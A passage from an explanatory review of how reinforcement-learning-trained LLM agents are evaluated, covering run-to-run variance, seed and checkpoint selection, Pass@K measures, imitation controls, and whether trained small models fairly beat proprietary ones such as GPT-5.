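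Bold type in a results table marks the highest number, even if its lead falls short of that threshold. Six of the 26 task types have five tasks or fewer. If two models each had a true success rate of 60% on a type with five tasks, the trained one would score higher 37% of the time by chance.

A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which here raises the threshold for *z* to about 3.1. Two of the trained agent's eight wins over o3 exceed this threshold, those for testing conductivity and finding things in SciWorld. Two of o3's eleven wins also exceed it, those for the Bamboogle questions (*z* = 5.8) and the combined GitLab and forum tasks (*z* = 3.4), though the latter result is less secure because the formula is unreliable with only ten tasks. Such a strict threshold will also miss some real differences, especially in columns with few tasks.

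### Running the same agent again

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies across identical runs. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs a fault in real software and automated tests check the repair. They ran each combination of three open-weight models, two harnesses and two randomness settings ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration.

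The agent DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. For the same score on 500 tasks, the standard error formula gives a total of 2.1 points. The variances are the squares of these figures, so about half of the total variance comes from differences between runs and half from the choice of tasks. On a test of 50 tasks, the same agent's standard deviation between runs would be nearly 5 points.

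Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word, didn't remove the variation. Rounding and the way the software groups requests still cause small differences, which then grow. In one pair of runs, a Qwen model's reasoning about a bug in Django, a web framework, was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the 94th, one run continued with a plan to "search" for the relevant code and the other with a plan to "check" it. The first run looked inside a single file and put the fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

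Scores can vary more between runs when tasks are longer. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) tested five models on tool use with ten seeds each. Their scores were stable on single-turn tasks but deviated by up to about 3% on multi-turn ones. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that at the median level of variation, each agent needs about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement with 80% power, 36 to detect a 1-point improvement, and only 2 to detect a 5-point improvement. These figures account only for randomness between runs on a fixed set of tasks, so a detected improvement may not carry over to other tasks.

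An average score can also hide how reliable an agent is. DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on extracting data from a deliberately faulty service. GPT-4o ranked fifth by average but scored 0 in its worst case, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787 out of 1.

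### Training the same agent again

Training randomness matters when the claim is about a training method. A researcher can show that one particular set of weights beats GPT-4o with enough tasks and enough evaluation runs, but showing that a method produces agents that beat GPT-4o requires training more than one agent with it.

Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, made one of the largest attempts to study this for web agents. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate successful trajectories from a 70-billion-parameter one, then trained it further with GRPO. The tasks came from MiniWoB++, which has short exercises such as picking a date, and WorkArena, which has office work such as filling in forms and ordering equipment. They ran 1,370 configurations, varying settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the randomness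 of the model's choices.

Repeating every configuration with several seeds would have taken too much compute, so they used the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling existing results. They drew a sample of runs at random from the 1,370, allowing repeats, and noted which value of each setting the best run had used. They did this 1,000 times. A value that comes out best in most of the samples is probably a good choice, while one that does so only occasionally may have been lucky.

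The best settings depended on how much imitation learning came before reinforcement learning. Focusing on tasks of medium difficulty helped a model that started reinforcement learning from scratch but hurt one that had already learned by imitation. The usual limits on how far one update may move the model helped the model trained by imitation and hurt the one starting from scratch. A decoding temperature of 0.25 was best throughout. A team that tries only one configuration may therefore be measuring the effect of its settings as much as its method. The study provides less evidence about seeds because it rarely isolates them from the other settings. Vattikonda and colleagues also acknowledge that a more exhaustive search could change their conclusions.

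Their main results, in per cent with standard errors, include these:

| Model | MiniWoB++, new goals | WorkArena, new goals | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, imitation only | 55.2 ± 2.5 | 28.4 ± 2.0 | 26.4 ± 2.0 |
| Llama 8B, imitation and reinforcement learning | 67.2 ± 2.1 | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 28.8 ± 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.7 ± 2.1 | 42.1 ± 3.2 | 55.7 ± 5.9 |

New goals are fresh versions of tasks from training, and new tasks are of kinds the model never trained on. On MiniWoB++, reinforcement learning adds 12 points, well beyond what chance would explain (*z* = 3.7), and the trained agent's score is statistically indistinguishable from GPT-4o's. On WorkArena's new tasks, reinforcement learning adds 2.4 points, a gain that could be due to chance, and GPT-4o scores 27 points higher than the trained agent.

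But these standard errors cover only variation in testing, not variation between training seeds, because Vattikonda and colleagues computed them separately for each of two seeds and then averaged them. The two seeds were also the best of ten. They were chosen to make the comparison with imitation fair, since the imitation run they built on was in the top tenth of its kind. But GPT-4o's score is a plain average over 100 runs, so the selection favors the trained agent in this comparison. If the results of ten seeds follow a bell curve, the best two average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean.

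Estimates of how much the random seed affects scores vary widely. In *DAGent* (2026), the scores of search agents trained with three seeds had standard deviations below 1.6 points on three benchmarks, and no seed reversed the ranking of the two training methods. Three runs in *WinDOM* (2026), which trains models to locate items on a screen in a single step, differed by at most 0.9 points. By contrast, in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which didn't involve agents, changing only the seed of a fine-tuning run moved scores about twice as much as the sampling error on 1,000 test items.

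Small differences between methods are the most likely to reverse when the random seed changes. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new method with GRPO on mathematics problems. With one attempt per problem, the new method scores 8.6% and GRPO 7.6% with the main experiment's seed, but GRPO leads with the other two seeds. With 256 attempts, the new method leads with all three. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) compares methods for training agents on simulated household tasks. Two of the methods swap places between two seeds on a measure of how quickly success rises during training, but the new method's final success rate is higher than the basic method's with both seeds, by 16 points on average.

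A "±" in a table may not measure variation between training runs. In *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), for example, the figures for the new method come from three test runs of one trained model. Xi and colleagues report a single score for each trained agent, with no error bar. Their staged agent leads the version trained with a fixed turn limit by 4.2 points, which gives an unpaired *z* of about 1.8 before accounting for variation between training seeds. It leads in all five environments, which makes a real effect more likely, but a second training run of each agent would be better evidence.

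### Choosing the best checkpoint

During training, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and report the score of one. If they test every checkpoint on the test tasks and report the best score, they are partly selecting for luck. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 22%, and their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the ten will score about 28% on average. This selection inflates the trained model's score but not the score of a proprietary model that the researchers test once.

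Scores can vary a lot between training checkpoints. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), checkpoints from the training runs behind two released models passed between 14 and 19 of 19 tests, and each released model had the highest score in its run. *SPG* (2025) describes reporting the best checkpoint as a widely used practice in reinforcement learning for language models.

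*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) estimates the bonus from reporting the best checkpoint in training on mathematics and code. Compared with stopping every run at the same point, it added 1.98 points to the average score of the existing methods and 1.71 to that of the new ones. The bonus nearly cancels when researchers compare two trained models, but not when they compare a trained model with GPT-4o. Two points would also be enough to turn the AgentGym-RL agent's narrow deficit against o3 into a lead.

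Choosing a checkpoint by its test score doesn't always inflate that score. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), choosing checkpoints on one part of the test prompts and scoring them on the rest gave the same results as using the full set. But researchers can't know this without checking, so it is safer to choose on separate tasks. *PivotOPD* (2026) uses 128 validation tasks to choose a checkpoint for its household-task agents and averages its results over three seeds. Where no validation tasks exist, researchers can split the test set, as *SPG* does, then choose a checkpoint on one half and report its score on the other, though a 50-task test would leave only 25 tasks for the reported score.

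## What does comparison with the same model before training show?

A statistical test can show that a difference is real, but finding its cause depends on how the comparison is designed. If a trained agent and its base model are tested on the same tasks with the same harness and budget, any gap too large to be chance must come from the training. AgentGym-RL's overall gain meets these conditions.

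The comparison doesn't show whether the model became better at planning or only learned which commands the environment accepts. In one SciWorld example from Xi and colleagues, the base model issues invalid actions and tries to use objects that don't respond. A model that does this will fail however well it plans. Wang and Ammanabrolu give their agents no list of valid commands, so the agents have to discover them. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 17% to 88% on simple text adventures, and some of that gain presumably came from learning the valid commands.

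Training may also make a model reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. Researchers test for this by giving the model many attempts at each task before and after training.

### One attempt and many

Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K independent attempts at a task succeeds. If a model makes *n* attempts and *c* of them succeed, the usual estimate is

Pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

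where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts out of *n*. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, Pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Suppose training raises a model's chance of success from 5% to 60% on every task. With one attempt per task, the trained model leads by 55 points. With 64 attempts per task, the base model solves 96% of the tasks and the trained model solves practically all of them. The lead almost disappears because the base model could already solve these tasks, though rarely.

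Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a stronger version of this pattern on single-turn problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but their base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training while Pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some others.

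A model given hundreds of tries can guess the answer to a mathematics problem, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes on GSM8K, a set of school problems. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 questions. Guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes its tests. Their evidence that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning is weaker, since part of it comes from only two competition problems.

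Later studies disagree about how general the result is. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe one study reporting that longer training extends what a model can solve, and others attributing apparent gains to new combinations of existing skills or to behaviour latent in the base model. Yue and colleagues found that training the base model to imitate a stronger one extended what it could solve. They also suggested that reinforcement learning might do the same if the model could interact with an environment over many turns.

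One reason to expect a difference is that errors compound over many turns. An agent with a 50% chance of choosing the right action at each of 20 turns would complete a task that allows no mistakes about once in a million attempts. Training that makes each choice more reliable could make such a task achievable, even though the base model could already produce every action it requires.

Xi and colleagues measured Pass@K for AgentGym-RL but describe the results differently in the two versions of their paper. In the first version, they report that with 64 attempts the trained model is 5.5% better than its base in search and 7.05% better in SciWorld. With one attempt, it leads by 19.5 and 55.5 points. If the 64-attempt figures are also in points, most of the lead disappears with more attempts, though the trained model stays ahead. In the conference submission, they drop both percentages and write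 that the trained model's Pass@2 in SciWorld exceeds the Pass@64 of every baseline.

These statements are hard to reconcile. Both can be true only if the trained model gains less than about 7 points between 2 and 64 attempts. The trained model solves 57% of SciWorld tasks with one attempt, so the base model would also have to solve about 50% or more with 64. A model with an average success rate of 1.5% per attempt can solve at most 1 − 0.985⁶⁴, or 62%, of tasks in 64 attempts, and only if its chance is the same on every task. If it had no chance on half of them, it could solve at most 43%. The 1.5% comes from three successes in 200 tasks, so the true rate could be higher. Still, the 7.05% figure looks doubtful, and neither side of the dispute should rely on it.

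### Attempts and turns together

An agent's chance of success depends on how many attempts it gets and how many turns it can take in each. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced Pass@(K,T), the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds when each may take at most T turns. More attempts can't always make up for too few turns. For example, an agent that doesn't know the nationality of a film's director may have to search for the director's name and then for that person's nationality, so one search per attempt is too few.

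Zhai and colleagues trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 questions from HotPotQA, where each question requires facts from two documents. They trained one by reinforcement learning with GRPO and the other by imitation of model solutions. They tested the original model and both trained versions on comparison questions, where the agent can look up the two facts separately, and on bridge questions, where the second search depends on the result of the first. They also tested all three on mathematics problems without a search tool, where training on search shouldn't matter. The table shows how many of 100 problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt where searching was possible.

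| Problems | Base | Imitation | Reinforcement learning (RL) | Solved by RL model but not base | Solved by base but not RL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extended what the agent can do on bridge questions, but the numbers are small. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would happen 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives a split of 10 to 2, and one at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The base model may also be able to answer a question that it fails 64 times. If it had a 1% chance per attempt, it would fail all 64 more than half the time.

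On bridge questions, the trained model did slightly worse than the base model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) and overtook it only with more attempts. This is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. More varied behaviour could produce the same pattern, because variety slightly lowers accuracy on a single attempt but raises the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. The trained model did vary its searches somewhat more, averaging 45.5 different query sequences per question against the base model's 40.1. Zhai and colleagues tested only one temperature setting, and they list testing others among the most important next steps.

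Their results also show how much the answer format can matter. When they allowed no searches, the base model solved only 6 of the 100 comparison questions with 64 attempts at each, while the imitation model solved 67. Many such questions have only two plausible answers, so 64 guesses should usually include the right one. The base model probably failed to give an answer in most attempts, and the imitation model had learned to give one.

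Zhu and colleagues applied Pass@(K,T) to longer tasks. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly with GRPO, and used four benchmarks:

- In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees which tests it fails and revises it.
- BFCL tests whether the agent can call software tools correctly.
- InterCode-SQL asks the agent to query a database.
- FrozenLake asks the agent to find its way across a grid.

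With the full turn budget, the trained models continued to outperform their base models as the number of attempts rose to 128. The result also held with two other training algorithms and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Together, these results provide broader evidence than the HotPotQA experiment did that multi-turn training can expand the range of tasks a model can solve, at least within 128 attempts.

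The advantage depended on the number of turns. The table gives Pass@8, in per cent, for the 4-billion-parameter models with a quarter of the turn budget and with the full budget. BudgetMix is a modified training method described below.

| Benchmark (full budget) | Base, quarter | GRPO, quarter | BudgetMix, quarter | Base, full | GRPO, full | BudgetMix, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-MT (10 turns) | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
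| BFCL (24 turns) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL (10 turns) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| FrozenLake (70 turns) | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |

Ordinary GRPO training adds between 3.8 and 12.5 points with the full budget, but the trained model has no lead on any benchmark with a quarter of that budget. The 8-billion-parameter model falls further behind its base on DeepCoder-MT, scoring 31.5% after training and 42.8% before. Impossible tasks don't explain that result. A short budget makes some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks impossible, but an agent can in principle solve any DeepCoder-MT task in one turn.

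Unfamiliarity with short turn budgets may explain part of it. The prompt states how many turns are allowed and how many remain, but ordinary training always used the full budget, so the trained model may have kept working as if it had time to make corrections.

Wang and Ammanabrolu found a similar dependence in SWE-Gym, a set of software repair tasks. With 10 tool calls, the base and trained models both scored 3%. With 40 calls, the base model scored 4% and the trained model 22%. They also lengthened the agent's context when they allowed more calls, so the extra calls may not explain the whole gain. In their text adventures, training raised success from 5% to 55% even when agents had only 6 steps for tasks that take at least 4.

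### Better actions or better recovery

Zhu and colleagues next asked whether the trained model chooses better actions. They couldn't tell from full attempts because the two models soon end up in different situations. So they took equal numbers of situations from the middle of each model's attempts and had each model propose 16 next actions for every situation.

For FrozenLake, they scored these actions by calculating exactly how good each move was if the agent played perfectly afterwards. For DeepCoder-MT, they used the share of tests that the submitted program passed. They then repeated the comparison in situations that followed an error, and measured how often each model succeeded when it continued from there.

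| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model chose the better action, all situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Trained model chose the better action, after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Trained model's success when continuing after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |
| Base model's success when continuing after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |

The trained model was no better overall at choosing the next action, but it was clearly better after something had gone wrong. It also did slightly worse than the base model early in attempts and pulled ahead only later. This fits the forum task from AgentGym-RL, where only the trained model got out of a dead end.

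Zhu and colleagues created the errors artificially. In FrozenLake they made a random move that took the agent further from the goal, and in DeepCoder-MT they had a smaller model damage the program. They describe both as proxies. Another test, on BFCL, used 191 real tool-call errors from the two models' own attempts. The trained model corrected 79 of them (41.4%) in its next action, and the base model corrected 52 (27.2%). The gap is about 2.9 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

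The DeepCoder-MT measure may underrate the trained model because it counts only the tests passed, and an agent can also learn from submitting a rough program and reading the test results. FrozenLake has a more exact measure, and the trained model did even worse there. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.097. Zhu and colleagues warn that this pattern is risky when actions can't be undone, as in financial transactions or database changes.

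As a remedy, BudgetMix picks a turn budget at random for each training task, from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full budget, and tells the model what it is. An attempt that runs out of turns gets no reward. Shorter budgets leave less room for corrections, so the reward depends more on acting well early. With a quarter of the full budget, models trained with BudgetMix scored 7.5 points higher than those trained the ordinary way, averaged over the four benchmarks, both model sizes and three training algorithms. The gap was 5.3 points with half the budget, 4.0 with three quarters and about 1.3 with the full budget. The full-budget gap is small enough that it could depend on the training seed.

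BudgetMix also beat the base model on every benchmark at each of the shorter budgets and largely prevented the decline in the quality of single actions. The weakness therefore seems to come from always training with a generous budget. It would not show up in a paper that tests its agent only at the full budget.

### Further controls

An imitation control can show whether reinforcement learning was necessary. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to generate several attempts at each task, keep the successful ones and train a model to imitate them. A base model trained on its own successes on the training tasks practices the action format and sees examples of what works. If it then performs as well as the model trained by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning added little beyond imitation.

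*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used this kind of imitation first, which helped the agent interact correctly with its environment. More than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning then raised its score further, to 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that imitation handles much of the format problem and that reinforcement learning can add something beyond imitation. But a model may improve simply because it gets more training, so the fairest control would continue the imitation with the same number of attempts.

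Zhai and colleagues ran an imitation control on the same questions and gave every model the same number of test attempts. On bridge questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that the imitation model missed, and the imitation model solved one that the reinforcement learning model missed. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. However, the imitation model learned from solutions that Zhai and colleagues built from the dataset's annotations and a fixed template, and it used only about a third as many different query sequences as the base model. Imitating the base model's own successes might have preserved more of that variety. Imitation training took about 12 minutes and reinforcement learning about 55 hours on one graphics processor, so the control adds little compute.

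Yang and colleagues and Vattikonda and colleagues report a different kind of control, the scores of small models that had gained some of the skill of larger models by imitating them. These scores show what reinforcement learning added after imitation, but not whether a small model could have done as well by imitating its own outputs.

If a paper reports the trained agent's best result from several attempts, the base model should get the same number of attempts. Giving both models many attempts, as Zhu and colleagues do, helps to show whether training let the agent solve new tasks or made it more reliable on tasks the base model could already solve occasionally. But a high Pass@64 is of little use to someone who has no scorer to pick out the successful attempt, or whose task allows only one try, so for them greater reliability is an improvement even without any newly solved tasks.

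The base model should also get a good prompt. Researchers often develop a prompt and then train the model with it for hundreds of steps, so only the trained model has adapted to it. *GEPA* (2025) shows how much a better prompt can improve results. Its method keeps the weights fixed and has a language model revise the prompt after reflecting on earlier attempts. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, it reached 38.61% after 678 attempts, while GRPO reached 35.88% after 24,000. It beat GRPO on five of six tasks, by 0.7 to 19 points, and lost on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems.

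Those results show that a base model's score with one untuned prompt can understate what the same weights can do, but not that a prompt could replace training in long tasks like those in WebArena or SciWorld. Running AgentGym-RL's base model again in SciWorld with a tuned prompt and worked examples of valid commands would help show how much of the gain from training there came from learning the format.

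## Is it a fair contest if only one side practised in the test environment?

In a comparison with the base model, practice in the environment is what the researchers want to measure. In a comparison with GPT-5 or o3, it may make the contest unfair. The objection has three premises:

- The trained agent has practised a great deal in the test environment. One pass through AgentGym-RL's 372 WebArena training tasks, with four attempts at each, comes to 1,488 attempts.
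- The proprietary model meets the environment for the first time and has only the prompt to go on.
- Practice in one environment raises the score there much more than it raises ability in general.

If all three are true, the gap between the two models mixes ability with practice:

gap = (trained model's score before practice − opponent's score) + gain from practice.

A small model can be far behind on the first term and still win on the total.

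People usually defend such a comparison by pointing out that some users want an agent that has practised in their own environment. A firm whose staff enter orders into one internal system has little interest in how an agent would do on a system it wasn't trained on. The firm can train a small open-weight model on its own system and benefit from the improvement there. This is a good defence if the question is which agent to use in that one environment, but it does not support the claim that the small model has become as capable as the large one.

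Even the firm should compare against the best version of GPT-5 that the same money would buy, because it could also prepare the proprietary model for the task with worked examples or a tuned prompt.

The third premise is the one that experiments can test, and the results depend on how far the test is from the training.

### New tasks in a familiar environment

The kind of test closest to training uses the same task templates with new details. For example, changing the name of the forum in the "pittsburgh" task makes a new task with the same steps. In the WorkArena results of Vattikonda and colleagues, reinforcement learning helped more on new versions of the training tasks than on new kinds of task in the same environment. GPT-4o's lead was four times as large on the new kinds of task as on the new versions.

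AgentGym-RL's WebArena test is somewhere between these two. The 50 test tasks are separate from the 372 training tasks, but both sets use the same websites, and Xi and colleagues don't say whether the sets share task templates. If the split was random, each task that shares a template with a test task had an 88% chance of being in the training set.

Practice carries over well between tasks in the same environment. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), who include much of the AgentGym-RL team, tested this in a follow-up paper, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They sorted tasks into easy and hard ones by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved them, then trained the model on the easy ones only. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description, the model's score on the hard tasks rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. Training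 on the hard tasks themselves raised it to 81.4%, so the easy tasks alone were enough for nearly all of the gain.

### New websites

Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *WebGym*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to operate live websites from screenshots, and tested it only on sites that were absent from its training tasks.

They gathered tasks from ten public collections and had GPT-4o write a rubric for each, listing the facts that a successful attempt must establish. They also had it break long tasks into shorter ones. For example, one task asks for an upcoming concert by a prize-winning pianist. Its rubric has nine facts in three groups, which cover the concert's eligibility, the pianist and the event details. The task yields five easier ones, each covering some of these groups. For the test, they chose 1,167 tasks, each from a different website, and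 removed every training task on those sites. That left 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 websites.

Holding out a whole benchmark would have been simpler, but Bai and colleagues consider it unreliable because many benchmarks share websites and task patterns. An agent tested on a "new" benchmark may therefore be working on sites it saw in training.

| Model | Training in WebGym | Success rate on unseen websites |
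|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | none | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | reinforcement learning | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | none | 27.1% |
| GPT-5-Thinking | none | 29.8% |

GPT-5-Thinking was tested on only 300 randomly chosen tasks, to save money. GPT-4o scored 25.6% on the same subset, so the subset was not unusually easy. The trained model leads GPT-5-Thinking by 13.1 points, which is more than four standard errors.

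This design deals with the most obvious version of the objection. The agent can't have learned the test sites' menus and page layouts during this training, so whatever it learned has to work on sites it didn't train on. Variety in the training tasks seems to help. When Bai and colleagues removed half of the subject areas, the best score in that experiment fell from 34.5% to 31.0%, a difference of less than two standard errors. Repetition doesn't explain the drop, since about 150,000 tasks remained and the training used only about 36,000 attempts.

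The trained agent still benefits from practice. Its training and test tasks come from the same ten collections, so it knows the style of request. It has also practised with the same scorer, since GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and judged most attempts in both training and testing. GPT-4o looks for evidence in selected screenshots, so an agent might learn to put the evidence on the screen where the judge will find it. GPT-5-Thinking had no chance to learn this useful habit. Bai and colleagues compared the judge with human ratings on 80 attempts, which supports its general accuracy. Checking whether the judge favours the trained agent would require separate human ratings for that agent and GPT-5-Thinking.

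The 42.9% is also the peak of a curve measured on the test set, after several rounds of choosing settings by their results on that set. Such selection usually adds a few points, which wouldn't remove a 13-point lead. The harness also differed, since the proprietary models clicked on numbered labels while the Qwen model gave screen coordinates. Even so, WebGym is much better evidence of general browsing skill than a test on familiar sites would be.

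### New kinds of environment

Browsing a new website still uses the same browser and the same actions. In their follow-up study, Xi and colleagues went further and trained a separate model in each of five environments, then tested each one in all five. Besides WebShop, TextCraft and BabyAI, they used SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine, and ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter models, in per cent, averaged over eight attempts per task:

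| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

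The bold figures are for models tested in the environment where they were trained. On average, training raised the score by 41.5 points in that environment and by 3.4 points in the others. Most of that smaller gain comes from BabyAI, where all four models trained elsewhere improved on the base model. In SearchQA and ALFWorld, models trained elsewhere did slightly worse than the base model on average.

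Training in BabyAI cut one model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. One possible reason is that BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step and WebShop doesn't. But the WebShop score of a 3-billion-parameter model trained in the same way rose from 15.3% to 28.4%, so a single result is weak evidence.

The table is also relevant to AgentGym-RL's average of 61.8%, which probably combines five separately trained models. In the follow-up, the five specialists average 78.9% when each is tested only in the environment it was trained in, but the best single specialist averages 53.0% across all five environments.

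Training in one narrow environment may be a poor way to produce general skill. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that agents transfer better when trained in environments that provide richer information about their state and require more complex planning. Another approach is to train in thousands of environments at once. Du, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, turned programming problems into small environments in which the agent has to call tools. In one, the agent must find the number closest to 8 in a hidden sorted list (2, 5, 9, 14, 20). It can ask for the length of the list and the target, look at one position at a time, and submit an answer.

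The resulting collection, CodeGym, has about 13,000 environments. Du and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for about 100 updates, each using eight attempts at each of 512 tasks, or roughly 410,000 attempts in all. On 500 CodeGym environments it hadn't seen, its success rate rose from 30.1% to 81.0%. The starting score may be low partly because Du and colleagues kept only tasks the untrained model solved in at most one of four attempts.

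The model's average on six benchmarks outside CodeGym also rose, from 42.3% to 49.6%. The gain was 14.0 points on a sample of 50 ALFWorld problems and 13.0 on a simulated retail help desk, but only 1.2 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. So some skill from practice in CodeGym carried over to quite different tasks, though the average gain was about a seventh as large as in new CodeGym environments. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, gained 2.8 points on the outside benchmarks.

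These results offer mixed support for Du and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning is preferable to imitation. Imitating ready-made solutions lowered the outside average to 41.3%, but imitating a stronger model's successful attempts raised it to 47.9%, most of the way to the 49.6% reached with reinforcement learning. Their comparison includes no proprietary models, so it can't show whether the trained model would beat one on unfamiliar tasks.

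### AgentRL, at home and away

One study has enough data to compare practised and unpractised agents with GPT-5 on the same tasks. In *AgentRL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models on five kinds of task at once: ALFWorld, WebShop, questions about a database, questions about a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts), and jobs on a Linux system. They report that the trained models significantly outperform GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

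On these tasks, the trained 32-billion-parameter model averages 70.4%, up from 37.2% before training and ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking (58.2%) and GPT-5 (52.2%). Three quarters of its lead over Claude comes from ALFWorld and WebShop, for which Zhang and colleagues used the environments' official training sets. For the other three environments, they had o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 generate training tasks, and added an outside collection for the database. The lead over Claude is 2.0 points on the database tasks and 0.7 on the operating system tasks, but 12.6 on the knowledge graph tasks, so the origin of the training tasks doesn't fully explain why the lead varies.

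Zhang and colleagues also trained five 14-billion-parameter models, one for each kind of task, and tested each on all five. They don't compare these models with GPT-5, but we can because the tasks are the same. For each kind of task, the fourth column gives the average result of the four models trained on the other kinds.

| Test | Untrained 14B | GPT-5 | 14B trained on another task | 14B trained on this task | 14B trained on all five |
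|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 8.7 | 65.4 | 2.6 | 89.7 | 91.5 |
| Database | 48.4 | 63.2 | 55.9 | 73.9 | 72.2 |
| Knowledge graph | 35.3 | 64.1 | 26.1 | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Operating system | 26.0 | 34.5 | 39.3 | 39.8 | 43.6 |
| WebShop | 17.6 | 33.7 | 18.4 | 60.3 | 58.5 |
| Mean | 27.2 | 52.2 | 28.5 | 67.2 | 67.7 |

On the tasks they practised, the specialists started 25.0 points behind GPT-5, gained 40.0 from practice and finished 15.0 ahead. On tasks they hadn't practised, they gained about one point and stayed nearly 24 points behind. This strongly supports the objection, at least for models trained on one kind of task.

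The operating-system tasks are an exception. Models trained on other tasks did about as well there as the model trained on operating-system tasks, and better than GPT-5. This may be partly because they learned to finish within the turn limit. The untrained model ran out of turns in 44% of its operating-system attempts, compared with 12% for the model trained on all five kinds of task.

Learning to use the interface may also account for much of the gain in ALFWorld. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model properly completed only 7% of its attempts there, counting both right and wrong results. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 32.1% on ALFWorld in AgentRL but 66.8% on the 50 problems that Du and colleagues sampled, using a different action format. A model that struggles with the format can improve a lot by practising it, even before it learns anything about household tasks.

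In the last column, a single model trained on all five kinds of task averages 67.7%, practically the same as taking the best specialist for each test (67.8%). So a small model doesn't have to give up one environment to learn another, though this one was still tested only on kinds of task it had trained on.

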